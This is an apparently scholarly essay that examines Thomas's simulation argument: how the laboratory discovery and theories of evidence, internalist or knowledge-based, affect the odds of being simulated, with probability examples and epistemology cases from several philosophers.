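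Birch raises a similar issue with an example. Some people carry a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects. I hear that 60 per cent of people carry it, but only non-carriers can rely on hearing the true figure. Birch denies that my credence in being a carrier must then be at least 0.6. He argues that if I have no reason to think that I am a non-carrier, I have no reason to trust the figure. If I do have such a reason, I shouldn't rely on proportions alone.

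Calibration* uses only the ratio I should expect if I am a non-carrier, so I don't have to trust the figure outright. But Admissibility can fail, because hearing the figure may be evidence about whether I am a carrier. For example, if carriers never hear "60 per cent", hearing it proves that I am not one. Thomas therefore needs simulant people in R to have much the same evidence about computers as non-simulant people. This is plausible if the simulant people live in simulations of the 21st century.

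Whether they have the same evidence about everything else depends on what evidence is. This hardly affects the equation for the expected ratio, which is conditional on my being non-simulant. Thomas takes appearances to be generally accurate in that case, so it makes little difference whether my evidence is that the world is a certain way or only that it appears so.

The equation for the odds is more vulnerable, because it compares simulant people with non-simulant ones. On an internalist view of evidence, simulant people have much the same evidence as I do if the world looks much the same to them. On an externalist view, my evidence may include a fact that holds in few simulated worlds, for example that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. The Bayes factor could then be close to zero.

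### The secret laboratory

The two views of evidence also give different results if I find a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulations of whole worlds. Many people would take this as a sign that I am simulated too. Bostrom wrote in New Scientist (2006) that if we were about to switch on simulations of our own ancestors, we could be highly confident of being in a simulation ourselves, because reaching that point would be strong evidence that civilisations like ours neither die out too soon nor lose interest in such simulations. That would leave only the third of his alternatives.

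Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, agrees that a person is most likely to be simulated when she can create simulations herself. He imagines Margaret, a computer scientist whose program will run millions of simulations of her own past life, each indistinguishable from real life to the Margaret inside it. She concludes that she is almost certainly in a simulation already, unless the unsimulated Margaret would fail to finish the program or decide not to use it.

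Thomas allows that simulations containing exact duplicates of me may complicate matters. But finding ordinary simulations in a laboratory would hardly make it likely that I live in one of those, and he says that finding them need not raise the odds that I live in any simulation. He grants that the discovery could make High Expectation true, but Admissibility may then fail.

He illustrates this with the philosopher Peter J. Lewis's point that most simulated worlds probably contain few simulations of their own. Suppose the people at the ground level create 100 simulated worlds, and each of these contains 100 more, which contain none. There are then 10,101 worlds. If they all have the same population and I know all this, my odds of being simulant are 10,100 to 1. Now I learn that my own world contains simulations. This is true only of the ground level and the 100 worlds directly below it, so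 my odds fall to 100 to 1. I am still very probably simulant, but the discovery is evidence against it.

If simulated worlds never contained further simulations, the discovery would prove that I am non-simulant. Greene himself gives a reason why such nesting might be rare. The ground-level computers have to run every nested simulation, so the simulators may well shut a world down before its people can start simulations of their own.

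On an internalist view, I learn only that my world *appears* to contain simulations, because I can't see what is going on inside the laboratory's computers. If people in all 10,101 worlds are equally likely to come across such a laboratory, the Bayes factor is 1 and my odds stay at 10,100 to 1. They would rise only if simulant people were more likely than non-simulant people to come across one, and Thomas sees no reason to expect that.

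He could also redefine R to include only people whose worlds contain simulations. Nearly all I have learned would then be part of being in R, and Admissibility could hold again. But the ratio in this smaller class need not be higher than before. With his figures, it is 100 to 1, compared with 10,100 to 1 among people in general.

These calculations refute the claim that finding a laboratory *must* make me more confident that I am simulant, but Bostrom may still be right about somebody who starts out doubting that simulations exist. Suppose that, before assuming anything about myself, I give 0.9 credence to there being no simulations and 0.1 to there being 10,101 worlds. My odds of being simulant are then about 0.11 to 1, and learning that the laboratory's simulations are real raises them to 100 to 1. In Thomas's argument, 0.1 is instead the probability of those worlds given that I am non-simulant.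 My odds then start at 1,010 to 1, and the same discovery lowers them to 100 to 1.

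## What follows if evidence is more than appearance

Most of us would say we know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and that vast stretches of it were lifeless for billions of those years. Thomas uses this knowledge to state what he considers the most philosophically interesting objection to his own argument. Suppose that I am not a simulant and that my evidence is what I know. My evidence then includes the fact that my universe is *vast and mostly lifeless*. Most simulated universes may only look that way, since it would be easier to simulate a small inhabited region and fake the rest.

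Thomas has to decide whether to restrict the reference class, R, to people whose universe really is vast and mostly lifeless. If he does, few simulant people belong to R, so the expected ratio is low and High Expectation may be false. If R also includes people whose universe merely looks this way, the expected ratio can stay high, but then I have evidence beyond my membership in R, and few simulant people share it. That evidence lowers the odds that I am simulant, so Admissibility fails.

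### Why galaxies make a better example than eyes

*Are You a Sim?* uses daggers and eyes as examples. In 2021, Thomas worried that simulations rich enough to contain real hands might not be typical, in which case having hands would still be some evidence that one is not simulated. By 2024 he had answered that words like "hand" and "eyeballs" refer to whatever people in the speaker's world have.

This reply works less well for distant galaxies, because if the makers of a simulated world left them out, the lights in its sky may not correspond to anything.

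It is hard to say how common such worlds would be. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, asks how large our world would be if it were simulated. It might be the whole observable universe, 93 billion light-years across, or just one person's surroundings for ten minutes. He thinks we should give a substantial probability to its being so small that many of our everyday beliefs would be false. He mentions 10, 50 and 90 per cent without choosing between them. His main reason is that large simulations probably take more resources. People today run many small simulations as games and scientific projects, while planet-sized ones such as climate models represent people only in aggregate.

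Chalmers objects that large simulations hold more people. This is a good reason to think most simulant people live on a whole planet rather than in a single room, but it doesn't show that they live in a vast universe. A simulated Earth under a fake sky can hold just as many 21st-century people as one surrounded by hundreds of billions of galaxies. If fake skies take less computing power, most simulant people in R probably live under one.

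Another of Chalmers's points would help Thomas more. The simplest way to produce a convincing sky and fossil record may be to program a few laws of nature and let a universe develop. If most makers did this, most simulated universes might really be vast and mostly lifeless, and Thomas could include that fact in R with little loss. Thomas mentions this option but does not pursue it. Schwitzgebel doubts that the simplicity of the laws would make up for having to simulate so many extra objects and events.

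Thomas also has his own reason not to rely on it. High Expectation is plausible because, on Bostrom's estimates, simulations take extremely little computing power. They take so little because their makers can leave out whatever nobody is looking at. If every simulation had to contain the history of a vast universe, there would presumably be far fewer of them. The assumption that makes the expected ratio high therefore also makes it likely that most simulated skies are fake.

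### How far the odds fall

We can calculate the size of the problem with Thomas's 2021 formula. The odds that I am a simulant are at least *a*/*b* times the expected ratio, where *a* is the factor by which my evidence beyond being in R changes the odds, and *b* is the factor by which it changes the expected ratio.

Now let R include everyone whose universe *looks* vast and mostly lifeless, and let the only relevant addition to my evidence be that mine really is. Since Thomas takes things to be generally as they appear if I am non-simulant, the addition tells me nothing new about the ratio, and *b* is 1. The other factor, *a*, is the probability that my universe is vast and mostly lifeless if I am simulant, divided by the same probability if I am non-simulant, which is also 1. If one simulant person in a thousand lives in such a universe, *a* is 1/1,000. The formula then gives these minimum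 odds that I am simulant:

| Expected ratio in R | One simulant person in 1,000 lives in such a universe | No simulant person does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

With an expected ratio of a million, Sim survives even though my evidence includes a fact that 99.9 per cent of simulant people lack.

Building the fact into R gives the same numbers. All the non-simulant people stay in the reference class, but only one simulant person in a thousand does, so an expected ratio of 10 falls to 0.01 and a ratio of a million falls to 1,000. Admissibility now holds, because I have no further relevant evidence, and the minimum odds are again 0.01 and 1,000. Thomas's choice of R therefore affects which premise is in doubt, but not how likely I am to be simulant.

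Thomas may still need a theory of evidence, however high the ratio is. The vast and lifeless universe is only an example, and my total evidence includes everything else I know. An objector can pick whichever known fact is rarest in simulated worlds, perhaps one about the interior of a distant star. If no simulation contains that much detail, *a* is zero, and no ratio is high enough. Thomas therefore needs to show that such facts are not part of my evidence, or that I shouldn't rely on them.

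### Counting only appearances as evidence

One answer is to adopt an internalist view of evidence. My evidence is then at most that my universe *appears* vast and mostly lifeless, and Thomas can include this in R. If things appear the same way to 999 in 1,000 of the simulant people he was already counting, an expected ratio of a million falls only to 999,000.

Thomas warns that internalists still need to specify what our evidence is, because his framework requires evidence to be a proposition and it is not always clear which proposition they have in mind. Weatherson, for example, mentions the philosopher Laurence BonJour's view that our fundamental evidence consists of certain conscious states, namely the beliefs we are currently having. Suppose that a non-simulant person and her simulant twin both believe that their universe is vast and mostly lifeless. The evidence they share might be the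 proposition that they have this belief, or it might be the proposition they believe.

If the twins' evidence is that they believe the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, it is true of both and favours neither hypothesis. But if their evidence is that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, and no simulated universe is, then it implies that neither twin is simulant, so Sim is false for both. This follows even though the twins have exactly the same evidence, as internalists require. Thomas therefore needs their evidence to be not just the same but about appearances, which is how he defines the internalist view.

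Even then, "my universe appears vast and mostly lifeless" is shorthand for many smaller appearances, such as seeming to remember an astronomy lesson or seeming to see a photograph of a galaxy, since nobody experiences 10 billion years. This doesn't undermine Thomas's argument, because simulant people on a variant of 21st-century Earth would have such appearances too.

### Denying that I know

Thomas would prefer to keep an externalist view of evidence. He can even accept that evidence is knowledge, provided that I don't *know* that my universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Bostrom suggested something similar when he argued that people cannot trust appearances in a world full of illusions. But Bostrom was discussing a world in which most people are simulant. Thomas does not assume that ours is such a world, only that the expected ratio is high if I am non-simulant.

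His own reason starts from R defined by appearances alone. The objection leaves the equation for the expected ratio intact, so he can still derive:

Odds(simulant/non-simulant | R) ≥ Exp(ratio in R | E, and I am non-simulant)

Suppose that the expected ratio is 1,000 and that no simulated universe is vast and mostly lifeless. If I go by appearances alone and assume that I am either a simulant or a non-simulant person, the probability that my universe is vast and mostly lifeless is at most 1 in 1,001. Thomas thinks this kind of situation could prevent me from knowing that my universe is vast and mostly lifeless. He calls the position defensible but admits that he has no compelling argument for it.

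People often know things that are improbable given only part of their evidence. A woman may know that her friend has won the lottery, although this is very unlikely given only that he bought a ticket. But she has also seen the winning numbers, and his win is no longer improbable given everything that appears to her. In Thomas's case, the appearances already include every photograph and telescope reading, and the vast universe is still improbable given them.

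An externalist may reply that knowledge can survive very unfavourable probabilities. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, describes a clock with one hand and an unmarked dial. Suppose someone looking at it from a distance can judge the time to within five minutes either way. When the hand points to exactly four o'clock, the most she knows is that the time is between 3.55 and 4.05. If the hand were one second further on, she could not rule out that it was one second after 4.05, so she would no longer know this. The same goes for one second earlier, so she knows this only if the time is exactly four.

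If the hand moves in one-second steps, the woman's evidence leaves open 601 positions, and she knows that the hand is between 3.55 and 4.05 in only one of them. She does in fact know this, but the probability on her evidence that she knows it is 1 in 601. Smaller steps would make that probability lower. So Thomas cannot conclude that I don't know about the universe merely because I probably don't. But the clock case differs importantly from his. The woman's evidence makes it certain that the hand is between 3.55 and 4.05, and only her *knowing* this is improbable. In Thomas's case, the appearances make the vast universe itself improbable.

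Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, goes further, holding that people can, in extreme cases, know truths that are objectively improbable. An extreme case is a deduction from many premises whose small risks of error add up to a large one. On his view, knowledge requires safety, which is not a matter of probability. A belief is safe, roughly, if the person could not easily have held a similar belief that was false.

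Safety seems to favour the objector. In Chalmers's example, half the population has taken a drug that causes hallucinations, and someone who escaped it by chance could easily have been wrong about the cat in front of her. But no such chance process decided who would be simulated. If I live at the ground level, it isn't obvious that I could easily have lived anywhere else, even if simulant people vastly outnumber people at that level.

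Thomas has a better reply, based on how people learn about distant galaxies. Astronomers infer from photographs and instrument readings that the universe is 10 billion years old; nobody simply sees it. Simulant people have photographs and instruments in the same sense that they have eyes, so even an externalist can agree that they share most of the evidence from which astronomers start. If the conclusion is very improbable given all that evidence, it is hard to see how the inference could yield knowledge. Williamson's long deductions don't show how it could, because each of their premises is probable by itself.

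An objector would have a stronger case with a fact that people know without any such inference and that simulant people lack. But the facts we know most directly are about our own bodies and surroundings, and simulant people generally share those.

Denying the knowledge still has a drawback. Given the appearances, the vast universe is improbable largely because of what they suggest about the power of future computers. An astronomer who knew a lot about computing but had never thought about simulations might therefore not know how old the universe is. Thomas could say that only people who have considered his argument lose this knowledge, but then the astronomer would still have excellent evidence that she is non-simulant.

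### Knowing something and being unreasonable to believe it

Philosophers disagree about whether misleading evidence destroys knowledge. Some hold that it can undermine any knowledge, while others think that a person may still know something that has become unreasonable for her to believe (Nagel 2019, *Losing knowledge by thinking about thinking*). Thomas uses this second possibility in his last answer. He concedes that if I am non-simulant, I am in a position to know that my universe is vast and mostly lifeless, and that this knowledge would support great confidence that I am non-simulant. But he suggests that it may be reasonable for me to be less confident than my evidence supports.

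Lasonen Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, defends the idea with the example of Fred, who puts one red ball and one black ball into a bag. He then draws a ball 10,000 times, putting it back each time, and it is always red. Most philosophers would say he no longer knows there is a black ball in the bag, even if he still believes it. Lasonen Aarnio argues that he may still know it, since he saw the ball go in and it is still there. But Fred is unreasonable, because people who keep their beliefs against such evidence will often be wrong. Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, also reject the view that such counter-evidence rules out knowledge.

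It is less clear that Lasonen Aarnio's account supports Thomas. She calls people reasonable if they follow policies that tend to produce knowledge in "normal worlds", which are broadly like the world as we take it to be and do not contain masses of brains in vats. By this standard, even a brain in a vat is reasonable in trusting how things seem to it. Presumably a person who trusts her telescope is reasonable too, whether or not she is a simulant. Thomas could instead describe this person's policy as holding on to a belief that the appearances as a whole make improbable. That is a bad policy even in normal worlds, but the account does not settle which description is right. Thomas is careful not to attribute any view about simulations to Lasonen Aarnio.

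Thomas also cites Schoenfield's *Chilling out on epistemic rationality* (2012), which distinguishes what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. What she ought to believe depends partly on her cognitive abilities. Schoenfield imagines a detective with a mass of conflicting evidence. For example, 68 of 103 eyewitnesses say that Smith did it, but Jones's footprints were at the scene. On Schoenfield's view, this evidence supports some exact probability that Smith is guilty, but the detective need not have an exact degree of confidence. If a 69th witness names Smith, the detective may reasonably still have no idea who did it.

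A non-simulant person is limited too, because she cannot tell from the inside whether she really knows about the galaxies. She may well have to be less confident than her evidence allows. But if she followed the detective's example, she would have no idea whether she was simulant, rather than think it much more likely than not.

This answer also concedes more than the others. Sim is a claim about what my evidence supports, and Thomas has conceded that a non-simulant person's evidence may support the opposite, in which case Sim is false for her. He can still claim that she may reasonably give high odds to being simulant anyway.

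Thomas offers what he thinks is perhaps a better way to recover Sim. If I stop believing that the universe is as it seems, I also stop knowing it, because knowledge requires belief. If my evidence is what I know, it then shrinks to something that simulant people share, and Sim becomes true. This works only if my evidence is what I actually know, not everything I am in a position to know. I would also have to give up every belief of this kind, because if I still knew even one fact that no simulant person knows, the odds would stay at zero.

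The result is odd in any case. If two neighbours are both non-simulants, the stubborn one who keeps believing in the galaxies would have conclusive evidence of the truth, while the reasonable one would have strong evidence for something false. Lasonen Aarnio could accept this, since she thinks being foolish sometimes leaves people better off.

Thomas has become a little more cautious. In 2021 he used the distinction between evidence and reasonable belief only to strengthen his case for denying the knowledge, and he mentioned only in passing the option of giving up the view that evidence is knowledge. He concluded that high odds of being simulant may be "most reasonable" even for non-simulant people whose evidence supports the opposite. By May 2023, he had dropped the formula with *a* and *b*, set out the three answers separately with the internalist one first, and weakened "most reasonable"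 to "reasonable".
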